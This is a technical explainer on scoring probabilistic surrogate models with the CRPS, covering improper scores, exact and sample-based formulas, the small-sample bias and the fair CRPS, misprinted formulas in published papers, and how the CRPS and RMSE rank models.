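Coverage is the share of true outputs that fall inside a model's stated intervals. Suppose a modeller must supply 95% intervals and the only check is whether 95% of the outputs fall inside them. The modeller could return an interval from minus infinity to infinity for 19 runs out of 20 and an empty interval for the other one. Coverage would be exactly 95%, but the intervals would be useless. A surrogate that ignores its inputs could also pass by giving the same wide interval for every run.

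Average width has the opposite weakness. Narrow intervals are more informative, but if width is the only measure, a surrogate that returns single numbers gets the best possible score, zero, however inaccurate those numbers are.

Modellers often report coverage and width together, which is safer but can still mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a time series in which each value is conditionally normal, with a standard deviation that depends on the previous value. They compared three ways to build 95% intervals.

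| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution of the next value | 95.01% | 4.00 |
| The same fixed interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 |
| Designed to minimise average width at 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 |

The third method gets the smallest width and almost exactly the right coverage by making its intervals too wide at the easy steps and too narrow at the hard ones. When the standard deviation of the next value is 0.1, the interval extends 2.9 standard deviations each way. When the standard deviation is 5, the interval extends only 0.9 standard deviations each way and covers about 62% of outcomes. When it exceeds 7.36, the interval shrinks to a single point, so the method gives no error bars when the uncertainty is greatest.

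Gneiting and Raftery then used the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for outputs outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the output and the interval. This score is proper, and the intervals from the true distribution scored best. The fixed interval scored 68% worse and the width-minimising one 11% worse.

Without its spread term, the CRPS becomes $E|X - y|$, the unsquared area between the two curves, which favours surrogates with no error bars. No fixed number $x$ has a smaller expected distance $E|x - Y|$ than the median of $Y$, and averaging over draws of $X$ can't bring the distance below that minimum. The best prediction is therefore a single point at the median, however uncertain the output is. In the epidemic example, the surrogate with exactly the right probabilities has an average distance of 4,800, worse than the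 4,000 of one that always predicts no cases.

The sum of the squared error and the predictive variance is improper too. Lindgren explains that it looks attractive because it resembles the textbook formula for expected squared error, squared bias plus variance. But the variance in that formula is the true variance, not the model's predictive variance.

Gneiting and Raftery also showed the effect on real data, using 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each forecast consisted of five runs of a weather model. They converted each forecast into a normal distribution centred on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation $r$ times that of the runs, and looked for the $r$ with the best average score. The runs were too close together. The RMSE of their average was 3.30 millibars, while their typical spread was 2.13,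 so a sensible $r$ should be near the ratio of the two, 1.55.

The CRPS was best at $r = 1.62$. Two improper scores were best at much smaller values: $r = 0.02$ for the probability score, which is the probability that a forecast puts within 1 millibar of the observed pressure, and $r = 0.05$ for the linear score, which is the forecast's density at the observed pressure. Both measure something desirable, and meteorologists had used the probability score to assess real forecasts. But a forecaster maximises either one by putting nearly all the probability close to the most likely value. An analyst who relied on either score would have cut the spread by at least 95%, when it was already too narrow.

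### Deterministic simulators

For a deterministic simulator, the true output at each input is one number $y$, so $G$ has all its probability at $y$. $G$ is then always 0 or 1, so the integral of $G(1-G)$ is zero. The ideal CRPS is 0, and a surrogate reaches it only by predicting $y$ with no uncertainty. For a simulator with normal noise of standard deviation 0.4, even a perfect surrogate has an average CRPS of about 0.23.

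Propriety in this sense is of little use to someone who doesn't know $y$. It seems to imply that error bars should be zero, and it doesn't identify the right error bars for a surrogate whose mean is inaccurate. Two approaches give a more useful guarantee.

$G$ can be read as the modeller's own beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a forecaster who believes that the output follows some distribution and wants to minimise their expected penalty. Under a strictly proper rule, they can do this only by reporting that distribution. The output can be fixed and still uncertain to the modeller, just as a coin that has already landed is uncertain to someone who hasn't looked. A Gaussian process fits this reading well, since its predictive distribution is what someone should believe after seeing the runs if they accept the model's assumptions.

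Because the CRPS is proper, modellers minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose a modeller believes that the surrogate's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the standard deviation is actually 1. They would expect a CRPS of 0.28 from reporting 0.5 and 0.33 from reporting 1, so they report 0.5. The test set would then give a CRPS of about 0.61, whereas reporting 1 would have given 0.56. Many modellers also accept the software's default covariance function, and the resulting distribution probably does not represent anyone's beliefs.

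The other way is to average over test inputs. If the inputs are picked at random, the outputs vary between test runs even though the simulator is deterministic. Suppose a surrogate's means have errors of $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ at four equally likely test inputs, and the modeller must attach the same error distribution to every mean. The average CRPS over the four inputs is the expected CRPS of that distribution when the error is equally likely to be any of the four values. By the proof above, the best choice gives each value a probability of one quarter and scores 1.25. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 2.24, scores 1.31, and the means without error bars score 2. Propriety does favour error bars that match the actual errors in this case.

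The best error distribution depends on how much information the surrogate uses about each input. Suppose the errors of $-1$ and $1$ occur close to the training runs and the errors of $-3$ and $3$ occur far from them. A surrogate that uses this distance can give a narrow error distribution at the near inputs and a wide one at the far inputs. Its best average CRPS is 0.5 at the near inputs and 1.5 at the far ones, or 1.0 overall, which is lower than the 1.25 for the single error distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem, in which the inputs are random and the best report at each input is the distribution of the output given that input. For a deterministic simulator, a surrogate that made full use of the input would predict the output exactly, and the best score would again be 0. Error bars are optimal only for a surrogate that lacks some of this information, as every practical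 surrogate does.

Lindgren similarly suggests that when there may be no "true" distribution, the term can stand for properly calibrated uncertainty given the available observations. This is a useful standard even if nobody can write it down.

The guarantee for averages holds only for the population of inputs from which the test runs come. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the whole range but engineers later use the surrogate mostly in one corner, the error bars with the best average score may be wrong there. The wrong error bars can also score best by luck on a small test set. The guarantee for beliefs doesn't depend on the choice of inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the beliefs are any good.

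### What propriety does not promise

Many surrogates predict thousands of outputs at once, such as the temperature at every point of a grid, and their modellers average the CRPS over all of them. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) notes that this average is proper for each output's own distribution but not for the joint distribution. Suppose two outputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always take the same value. A surrogate that treats them as independent gets each one's probabilities right, so its average CRPS equals that of the correct surrogate. But it gives a probability of 0.25 to both being 1, when the true probability is 0.5.

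Propriety guarantees that no surrogate can score better on average than the true distribution, but it doesn't determine how two imperfect surrogates rank against each other. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. In the sea-level pressure study, the CRPS was best when the spread of the five runs was multiplied by 1.62, while the log score, which is also strictly proper, was best at 2.41.

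## Computing the CRPS from a predictive distribution

How to compute the CRPS depends on what the surrogate returns. For a normal distribution, a short formula gives the exact score. For samples or quantiles, the score is a sum, and a small sample makes it too high unless the modeller corrects for this. Software packages handle most of these calculations, but several published formulas contain errors, and some would reverse a ranking if programmed as printed.

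### Normal distributions

Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of a normal predictive distribution, and let $z = (y-m)/s$ be the error measured in stated standard deviations. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = s\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. Petit and colleagues print this version for Gaussian processes. It is the distance form again: the first two terms give the average distance from a draw to the truth, and the last gives half the average distance between two draws.

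At $z = 0$ the first term vanishes and $2\varphi(0)$ is 0.798, so subtracting 0.564 gives a score of $0.234s$. At $z = 1$ the score is $0.602s$, matching the earlier example that used the distance form. At $z = 2$ the first two terms are 1.909 and 0.108, and subtracting 0.564 from their sum gives $1.453s$. For larger errors the score approaches $|y-m| - 0.564s$, which is the absolute error minus a relatively small reduction for the predicted uncertainty. At $z = 3$ the score is within $0.001s$ of this value.

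The formula takes very little computation to evaluate. For a Gaussian process it doesn't need a separate test set, because the model can predict each training run from the others. Refitting the model $n$ times would be slow, but Petit and colleagues show how to avoid it. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix of the $n$ training outputs and $r$ the vector of those outputs minus the prior mean. If run $i$ is left out, the prediction for it has variance $1/(K^{-1})_{ii}$ and an error of $(K^{-1}r)_i/(K^{-1})_{ii}$. One matrix inverse gives every $z$ and $s$. It takes about $n^3$ operations, the same order as the likelihood that the software computes anyway.

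Most mistakes with this formula come from the inputs. Many Gaussian process packages return a variance, but the formula needs a standard deviation. For the surrogate with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 and a true output of 11, the score is 0.66, but entering the variance, 4, gives 1.03. A noise-free Gaussian process returns a standard deviation of 0 at its training runs, so computing $z$ would require dividing by zero. The correct score in that case is the absolute error.

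### Other distributions with an exact formula

*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) describes an R package with exact CRPS formulas for about 30 families of distributions, counting truncated and censored versions separately. Several of these suit surrogates. A Gaussian process that averages over its overall variance instead of fixing it usually returns a Student's t distribution. A truncated normal distribution suits an output that can't be negative. A censored normal also puts positive probability on the limit itself, which suits an epidemic model that often produces no cases. The Poisson and negative binomial distributions suit counts, and the generalised extreme value distribution suits maxima such as peak loads.

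When a modeller fits a Gaussian process to the logarithm of a positive output, the predictive distribution of the output itself is log-normal, and the modeller can compute the CRPS on either the log scale or the original scale. Suppose the surrogate predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm. True logarithms of 1 and −1 are equally far from the mean, so both score 0.60 on the log scale. On the original scale the true outputs are 2.72 and 0.37, and the log-normal formula gives scores of 1.00 and 0.46. Either scale is legitimate, but scores on different scales cannot be compared, and the choice of scale can change which surrogate scores better.

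### Mixtures of normals

Bayesian surrogates often return many normal distributions for one output. In *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, Zhu and Hainy (2026) combine simulator runs with physical measurements in a model built from two Gaussian processes. They represent uncertainty about the model's parameters with 1,000 draws from a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. Each draw implies its own normal distribution for the output, so the prediction is a mixture, or average, of 1,000 normal distributions.

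The distance form gives an exact score for a mixture. Let $A(d, v)$ be the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean $d$ and variance $v$:

$$A(d,v) = d\left(2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)-1\right) + 2\sqrt{v}\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right).$$

If component $i$ has weight $w_i$, mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \sum_i w_i\,A(y-m_i,\,s_i^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,A(m_i-m_j,\,s_i^2+s_j^2).$$

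The first sum is the average distance from a draw from the mixture to the truth. In the second, a draw from component $i$ and a draw from component $j$ differ by a normal variable whose variance is the sum of the two variances. The drawback is that a thousand components make a million pairs for every test run, or about half that using symmetry. Zhu and Hainy avoid this by scoring samples drawn from the mixture.

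Another shortcut is to replace the mixture with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Sauer, Cooper and Gramacy (2022), in *Vecchia-approximated Deep Gaussian Processes for Computer Experiments*, do this for deep Gaussian processes, in which the outputs of one Gaussian process become the inputs of another. They note that the predictive distribution is not strictly normal, but find that storing its mean and variance is a sufficient substitute for storing thousands of draws.

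The substitute works only when the components overlap. Suppose half of the parameter draws put the output near 8 and half near 12, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The matching normal distribution has mean 10 and standard deviation 2.06. If the true output is 10, the mixture scores 0.86 because it gives almost no probability to values near 10, but the normal distribution scores 0.48 because its density is highest there. If the true output is 12, the mixture scores 1.06 and the normal distribution 1.20. When the outputs follow the mixture, the normal distribution scores about 8% worse on average (1.23 against 1.14), so the shortcut penalizes the surrogate for an error that the normal approximation introduced. Jordan and colleagues give a similar warning about Model Evaluation Tools, a meteorological software package that fits a normal distribution to samples before scoring them.

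### Samples

Suppose the surrogate returns $M$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_M$. Replacing the averages in the distance form with averages over the samples gives

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,\,j}|x_i-x_j|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run from 1 to $M$, which makes the second sum a double sum.

Suppose a predictive distribution gives four samples, 7, 9, 10 and 14, and the true output is 11. The distances to the truth are 4, 2, 1 and 3, which average 2.5. The six pairs of samples are 2, 3, 7, 1, 5 and 4 apart, a total of 22. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 44, and dividing by $2 \cdot 4^2 = 32$ gives 1.375. The score is $2.5 - 1.375 = 1.125$.

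The double sum is slow for large $M$, but sorting the samples avoids it. In sorted order, the $i$-th sample is larger than $i-1$ others and smaller than $M-i$ others. The sum of the gaps between all pairs therefore adds this sample $i-1$ times and subtracts it $M-i$ times, for a net count of $2i-M-1$. For the four samples, the counts are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the weighted sum is $-21-9+10+42=22$, as before. NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.metrics.general.crps* contains the same algebra in its comments.

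scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, a page from the documentation of a Python package, gives a sorted version of the whole score. With $x_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest sample,

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\mathbf{1}\{y \le x_{(i)}\} - \frac{2i-1}{2M}\right)\big(x_{(i)}-y\big).$$

For the four samples the terms are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.375. They add up to 2.25, and multiplying by 2/4 gives 1.125 again. Sorting takes on the order of $M\log M$ steps and the sum takes $M$ more. With 1,000 samples that is roughly 10,000 steps, instead of going through half a million pairs.

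Some surrogates weight their samples unequally. A quantile regression forest, for example, returns the training outputs, with larger weights on those most relevant to the new input. *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) extends the sorted formula to this case. The fraction $(2i-1)/(2M)$ becomes the total weight of the smaller samples plus half the weight of $x_{(i)}$, and the factor $1/M$ becomes the weight of $x_{(i)}$.

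The samples have to represent the output, not just the surrogate's estimate of its mean. Zhu and Hainy draw a set of parameters and then an output from the normal distribution those parameters imply, so their samples include measurement noise as well as parameter uncertainty. Rumsey and colleagues build one of their predictive distributions by fitting 100 random forests to resampled versions of the training data and treating the 100 predictions as samples, "for better or for worse". The spread of those predictions reflects how much the fitted average would change with different data. If the simulator is noisy, a single run can fall much further from the average than that, so the samples will be too close together.

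### Why small samples raise the score

The sample formula is exact if the $M$ samples are the whole forecast. If they are random draws from the surrogate's distribution, the formula overestimates that distribution's CRPS by $D/(2M)$ on average, where $D$ is the expected distance between two independent draws. The error comes from the double sum, which runs over $M^2$ ordered pairs, including $M$ that pair a sample with itself and have a distance of zero. The expected average over all pairs is therefore $D(M-1)/M$, and the formula subtracts half of this instead of $D/2$. The first term, the average distance from the samples to the truth, is correct on average for any $M$.

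For a surrogate whose distribution is exactly right, the expected CRPS is $D/2$. The expected value of the sample formula is then

$$\frac{D}{2} + \frac{D}{2M} = \frac{D}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

The inflation is 10% with 10 samples and 1% with 100, regardless of the shape of the distribution. With one sample, the score is the absolute error of a single random draw, which is twice the correct value on average.

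This would matter little if it raised every surrogate's score by the same amount, but $D$ is larger for wider distributions, so they pay a larger extra penalty. Suppose the surrogate's distribution is normal with standard deviation $s$ and its errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2} - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

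and it is lowest at $k = s/\sigma = (M-1)/\sqrt{M^2+2M-1}$, which is always below 1. The table gives the size of both effects for $\sigma = 1$.

| Samples $M$ | Expected score of a calibrated surrogate | Ratio $k$ with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.575 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.570 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.565 | 1.00 |
| Exact formula | 0.564 | 1 |

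When the CRPS is computed from 10 samples, a surrogate with error bars 17% too narrow gets a better score than one with correct error bars. This is a serious problem for neural network emulators trained on the CRPS, since they usually produce only a few samples per training step and would learn to be overconfident.

MCMC draws can make the inflation worse. Successive draws tend to be similar, so the average distance between draws is smaller than it would be for independent draws, and the formula subtracts even less. A sample of 1,000 strongly correlated draws may have the bias of a much smaller independent sample.

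### The fair CRPS

The correction is to average over the $M(M-1)$ pairs of different samples and leave out the pairs of a sample with itself:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,\,j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

For the four samples above, the second term becomes 44/24, or 1.833, and the score falls from 1.125 to 0.667. If the samples are independent draws, the expected score now equals the CRPS of the distribution they came from, for any $M$ of at least 2. The word "fair" comes from Ferro, who called a score for samples fair if it is best on average when the samples come from the true distribution of the output. The plain formula is not fair, as the last column of the table shows.

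The right version depends on what the samples represent. The scoringrules documentation treats them as the forecast itself by default, because someone making a decision often has only those samples. On that reading, 10 samples are a worse forecast than 1,000 and should score worse. The documentation also mentions a drawback of this reading, that the forecast gives zero probability to any output above the largest sample.

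The fair version suits surrogates that can generate any number of samples. It also suits comparisons between surrogates with different numbers of samples, or between a sampled surrogate and a Gaussian process scored with the exact formula. If both the sampled surrogate and the Gaussian process had exactly the right distribution, the plain formula with 10 samples would give the sampled surrogate a score of 0.621, worse than the Gaussian process's 0.564. The difference would come only from representing one distribution by samples and the other by a formula.

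Modellers have to check which version their software uses. NVIDIA's physicsnemo library defaults to `biased=True`, and *crps*, the documentation for NVIDIA's earth2studio library, lists `fair=False` as the default. Both defaults give the plain version. *Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS) for Ensembles*, a tutorial for the Python package scores, offers two ways of treating an ensemble as a distribution.

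The fair score is correct on average, but in a single case it can be unaffected by an extreme sample. In sorted form, the fraction $(2i-1)/(2M)$ becomes $(i-1)/(M-1)$, which is 0 for the smallest sample and 1 for the largest. If the truth lies between those two samples, both drop out of the score. Replacing the 14 in the example with 1,000 leaves the fair score at 0.667 but raises the plain score from 1.125 to 62.75. With only two samples, the fair score is zero whenever the truth lies between them. Only the outermost sample on each side drops out, so extreme samples do raise the score when two or more fall on the same side of the truth. A surrogate that often produces extreme samples therefore still gets a worse average score over many test runs.

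Some developers of neural emulators use a compromise, the almost fair CRPS. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* lists the weight on the double sum for each version: $1/(2M^2)$ for the plain score, $1/(2M(M-1))$ for the fair score, and

$$\frac{M-1+\alpha}{2M^2(M-1)}$$

for the almost fair score. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain version and $\alpha = 1$ the fair one. In between, the score is a weighted average of the two, so a value of $\alpha$ just below 1 removes most of the bias and still leaves a small penalty on a stray extreme sample.

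### Quantiles

Some surrogates return a list of quantiles. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1, so the natural estimate is twice the average loss over the available levels. The sorted sample formula has this form, and each of its terms is the pinball loss of $x_{(i)}$ at the level $(2i-1)/(2M)$. The formula therefore treats 10 sorted samples as the 5%, 15%, ..., 95% quantiles, and a modeller who has quantiles at those levels can put them straight into the sample code.

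The result depends on which quantile levels are averaged. For a standard normal forecast of standard normal outputs, the true expected CRPS is 0.564. The ten evenly spaced levels from 5% to 95% give 0.568. The nine levels 10%, 20%, ..., 90% give 0.617, which is 9% too high because they omit the tails, where the expected loss is smallest. A median with a 95% interval (the levels 2.5%, 50% and 97.5%) gives 0.344, which is too low because two of the three levels are far out in the tails. Any of these averages is a sensible way to compare surrogates that report the same levels, but only the ten-level average is close enough to the CRPS to be listed beside scores from the exact formula.

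Well-placed quantiles are much more efficient than random draws. Ten evenly spaced quantiles inflate the expected score by 0.7%, compared with 10% for ten random draws. One of the emulators that Rumsey and colleagues tested is a neural network that learns the quantile function and produces samples by evaluating it at random levels. Using evenly spaced levels instead would remove most of the inflation with no extra computation. The fair correction assumes random draws, so it is wrong for quantiles. For the ten quantiles above, it gives 0.509, which is about 10% too low.

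### Numerical integration

If a surrogate returns only a cumulative distribution function with no matching formula, the remaining option is to integrate the squared gap numerically. The gap jumps at the true output, which integration routines handle badly, so it is better to split the integral there:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{y}F(z)^2\,dz + \int_{y}^{\infty}\big(1-F(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

To compute the CRPS by numerical integration, the user has to choose finite limits and a tolerance. The Python package climpred, which is used to assess climate predictions, has a score that, according to its documentation, assumes a normal distribution by default and lets the user set the limits and tolerance for other distributions. According to the scoringrules documentation, integration adds small errors.

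The integration limits can cause large errors. Suppose the forecast is standard normal and the integral runs from −5 to 5, which covers practically all of the forecast's probability. If the true output is 8, the correct score is 7.44, but the integral gives 4.44. The limits have to cover the true output as well as the distribution. Limits chosen from the distribution alone understate the score only for the worst misses, so overconfident surrogates benefit most.

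### Errors in printed formulas

Under Gneiting and Raftery's reward convention, the formula for the normal distribution is the negative of the one given here. Some authors copy it into papers that treat the CRPS as a penalty. Heo (2025), in *Fast and accurate emulation of complex dynamic simulators*, prints

$$s\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varphi(z) - z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)\right]$$

and then states that lower values mean better accuracy. Sauer and colleagues print the same formula in their supplement, and their main text also says that lower is better. Anyone who programmed the formula and followed the text would prefer the worst surrogate. All of its values are negative, and they keep falling as the errors grow or the error bars widen.

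The mistake probably didn't affect either paper's conclusions. Sauer and colleagues plot their CRPS values on logarithmic axes, which can't show negative numbers, so the plotted values must have the right sign. Heo compares an exact method with a Monte Carlo version of the same emulator. Their predictions differ by at most 0.000024 on the first test problem, a predator-prey model, so the CRPS could hardly separate them under either sign. The important difference is speed, 0.41 seconds per repetition against 90 seconds.

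The formula in Rumsey and colleagues' comparison of emulators is harder to spot, because it looks almost exactly like the fair CRPS:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\hat y_j-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j<k}|\hat y_j-\hat y_k|.$$

Here $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_M$ are the samples. The second sum runs over $j<k$, so it counts each pair once, but the divisor $2M(M-1)$ is correct for a sum that counts each pair twice. The printed formula therefore subtracts only half of the correct spread term. Its expected value equals that of the plain formula with two samples, for any $M$. So for normal errors it would favour a surrogate with $s = 0.38\sigma$, whose 95% intervals would contain only about 54% of the true outputs.

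The same paper gives a reason to think this is a misprint. Rumsey and colleagues rescale every output to a variance of 1 and state twice that their baseline model, which ignores the inputs, has an expected CRPS of 0.564. The correct formula gives that value, while the printed one would give 0.85.

The scoringrules documentation makes a smaller mistake by printing the quantile form as an integral without the factor of 2, although its sorted formula includes it. As printed, the integral would score a single-number prediction at half its absolute error. Omitting the factor for every surrogate doesn't change their ranking, but comparing one surrogate's CRPS with another's MAE would then make the first look twice as good as it is.

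### A check with a known answer

A short test can reveal all of these errors. It draws 10,000 true outputs from a standard normal distribution, scores a standard normal forecast against each one, and averages the scores. The expected score is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.564. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so the average should fall within about 0.01 of the expected score. If the code being tested takes samples, the test should draw a fresh set for each true output.

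| Average score | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0.564 | The code is right |
| −0.564 | The formula is the higher-is-better version |
| 0.282 | The quantile form lacks its factor of 2 |
| 0.621 | The code uses the plain formula with 10 samples |
| 0.846 | The spread term is half what it should be, or there are only two samples |
| 1.128 | The spread term is missing |
| 0 | The spread term lacks its factor of ½ |

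This test can't detect a variance entered in place of a standard deviation, because both are 1. Doubling the standard deviation of both the outputs and the forecast reveals the mistake. The average should then double to 1.128, but code that receives the variance returns about 1.31.

The last test is whether the code ranks surrogates correctly. The outputs remain standard normal, but the forecasts are zero-mean normals with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Their average scores should be about 0.61 and 0.66, both worse than the correct forecast's 0.564. If the code mistakenly halved the spread term, the overconfident forecast, with standard deviation 0.5, would score about 0.75 and rank ahead of the correct one, at about 0.85.

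## When the two scores rank models differently

RMSE and the CRPS rank two surrogates the same way when both have normal errors and equally good error bars. The rankings can differ when one surrogate's error bars are too narrow or too wide, when one surrogate's error bars better match how its accuracy varies across inputs, or when one surrogate makes a few very large errors. They can also differ when an output is skewed and one surrogate predicts the mean while the other predicts the median. A comparison can also go wrong if it scores a random sample from one surrogate but the mean of the other.

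### When the scores agree

Suppose a surrogate's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the surrogate states a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ at every input. The distance form of the CRPS then gives the expected score. The gap between a draw from the predictive distribution and the true output is normal with mean zero and variance $s^2+\sigma^2$, because the scatter of the draw and the error of the surrogate are independent. A normal variable with mean zero lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from zero, so the average distance to the truth is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Two draws differ by a normal variable with variance $2s^2$, so half their average distance is $s/\sqrt{\pi}$. Subtracting this, and writing $s = k\sigma$, gives

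$$E[\text{CRPS}] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,g(k), \qquad g(k) = \sqrt{2(1+k^2)} - k.$$

Since the errors average zero, σ is the RMSE on a large test set. The expected CRPS is therefore 0.564 times the RMSE, times a factor that depends only on $k$. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) uses the same formula for ensemble forecasts.

| Dispersion ratio $k$ | $g(k)$ | CRPS when the RMSE is 1 |
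|---|---|---|
| 0 (no error bars) | 1.414 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 1.081 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 1.162 | 0.656 |
| 2.83 | 1.414 | 0.798 |

The slope of $g$ is $\sqrt{2}\,k/\sqrt{1+k^2} - 1$, which is zero only at $k = 1$, so calibrated error bars give the lowest score. Error bars that are 20% too narrow or too wide raise the CRPS by only about 1%. At $k = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, the error bars are so wide that the surrogate scores the same as one that returns only its mean.

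If two surrogates have the same $k$, $g(k)$ cancels when we compare them, and the CRPS ranks them exactly as RMSE does. Surrogates often have similar enough values of $k$ that the same one scores best on both. In an example from *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), a full Gaussian process had the lowest RMSE in each of five cross-validation folds and also the lowest CRPS.

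A constant bias usually doesn't make the scores diverge either. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, give a longer formula for the expected CRPS that includes a bias. With $k = 1$, a bias of 0.2σ raises both the RMSE and the CRPS by 2%. The increases differ noticeably only when the bias is large. For example, a bias of σ raises the RMSE by 41% and the CRPS by 48%.

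### Error bars that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose surrogate A has an RMSE of 1.00 but predicts standard deviations half as large as they should be, and surrogate B has an RMSE of 1.05 and predicts correct standard deviations. A has the lower RMSE, but B has the lower CRPS, at $0.564 \times 1.05 = 0.592$ compared with $0.564 \times 1.081 = 0.610$ for A.

From the table, a calibrated surrogate ties on the CRPS with an overconfident one at $k = 0.5$ if the calibrated one's RMSE is 8.1% higher. If A's lead on RMSE were larger than that, A would win on both scores despite its narrow error bars. A surrogate with no error bars still beats a calibrated one on the CRPS if the calibrated one's RMSE is more than 41% higher. So the CRPS mostly measures accuracy, and wrong error bars overturn the RMSE ranking only if the RMSEs are fairly close or the error bars are very wrong.

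Doubling the error bars raises the CRPS by 16%, while halving them raises it by 8%. This may surprise engineers who regard overconfidence as the worse fault. If a surrogate will be used to decide whether a structure is safe, the CRPS alone penalizes narrow error bars too lightly.

This kind of disagreement is often easy to fix. If the modeller doubles all of A's standard deviations, its RMSE stays at 1.00 and its CRPS falls to 0.564, so A now beats B on both scores. This requires no new simulator runs, but the modeller needs some held-out runs to find the right factor. A modeller who instead chose B for its better original CRPS would lose A's more accurate mean predictions.

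Bias makes the right factor harder to determine. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020) point out in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error* that tuning a biased forecast on the CRPS makes its spread too large. For a bias of σ, the best $s$ is about 1.47σ, because the extra width partly compensates for the off-centre predictions. This gives a CRPS of 0.81σ, compared with 0.84σ for $s = \sigma$. If someone later removes the bias, the error bars will be 47% too wide. It is better to correct the bias before setting the spread.

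### Error bars that vary with the input

Two surrogates can have the same RMSE and the correct average variance but different CRPS values. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the inputs, such as those near the training runs, and 1.5 on the other half. The RMSE is $\sqrt{(0.25+2.25)/2} = 1.118$. A surrogate that predicts the correct standard deviation for each half has an expected CRPS of $0.564 \times (0.5+1.5)/2 = 0.564$. A surrogate with the same mean predictions but a predicted standard deviation of 1.118 everywhere has an expected CRPS of 0.604, which is 7% higher.

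No constant spread does much better than 1.118. The best, about 0.95, gives a CRPS of 0.601. The remaining gap comes from information about where the predictions are accurate and where they are not, which RMSE doesn't measure. The surrogate with a constant spread would tie on the CRPS if its RMSE were about 7% lower.

Leung and colleagues give a general formula for surrogates whose normal distributions are correct at each input. Let $h$ be the variance of the stated standard deviations divided by the square of their mean. Then

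$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{0.564}{\sqrt{1+h}} \times \text{RMSE}.$$

In the example, the stated standard deviations have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, so $h = 0.25$ and the factor is 0.505, which matches $0.564/1.118$. For a given RMSE, the CRPS is lower when the accuracy varies more, as long as the stated standard deviations vary with it.

Leung and colleagues tested the relationship on simulations of two-dimensional turbulence. They ran ensembles of four from each of 30 start dates, built so that the "true" run was statistically no different from the others. As the errors grew by several orders of magnitude, the CRPS followed the RMSE, but the ratio between them differed from the formula's prediction by up to a factor of two when the formula ignored $h$. A larger ensemble of 48, run from one start date, showed that the varying spread explained the gap. At one point $h$ reached about 1,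 which lowers the CRPS by 29% relative to the RMSE. The errors were not normal by then, but this had little effect on the ratio. All the ensembles were calibrated, so the simulations don't test the formula when $k$ differs from 1.

The advantage is smaller when the accuracy varies less. Stating the standard deviations correctly improves the CRPS by only 1% if they are 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. Leutbecher and Haiden found that the CRPS of weather forecasts is only weakly sensitive to day-to-day changes in spread. A surrogate whose predicted uncertainty is larger where it is less accurate may therefore be much more useful for choosing new simulator runs, even if its CRPS is only slightly better.

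Gaussian processes often have this problem because of their covariance functions. Most modellers use a stationary one, in which the correlation between two outputs depends only on the distance between their inputs. The error bars then widen at the same rate between runs everywhere, even where the function is smooth and easy to predict. *A Unifying Perspective on Non-Stationary Kernels for Deeper Gaussian Processes* (Noack, Luo and Risser, 2024) illustrates this with a function that oscillates quickly at both ends and is nearly straight in the middle. A stationary and a non-stationary covariance function gave similar means, but the non-stationary one gave much narrower error bars in the middle.

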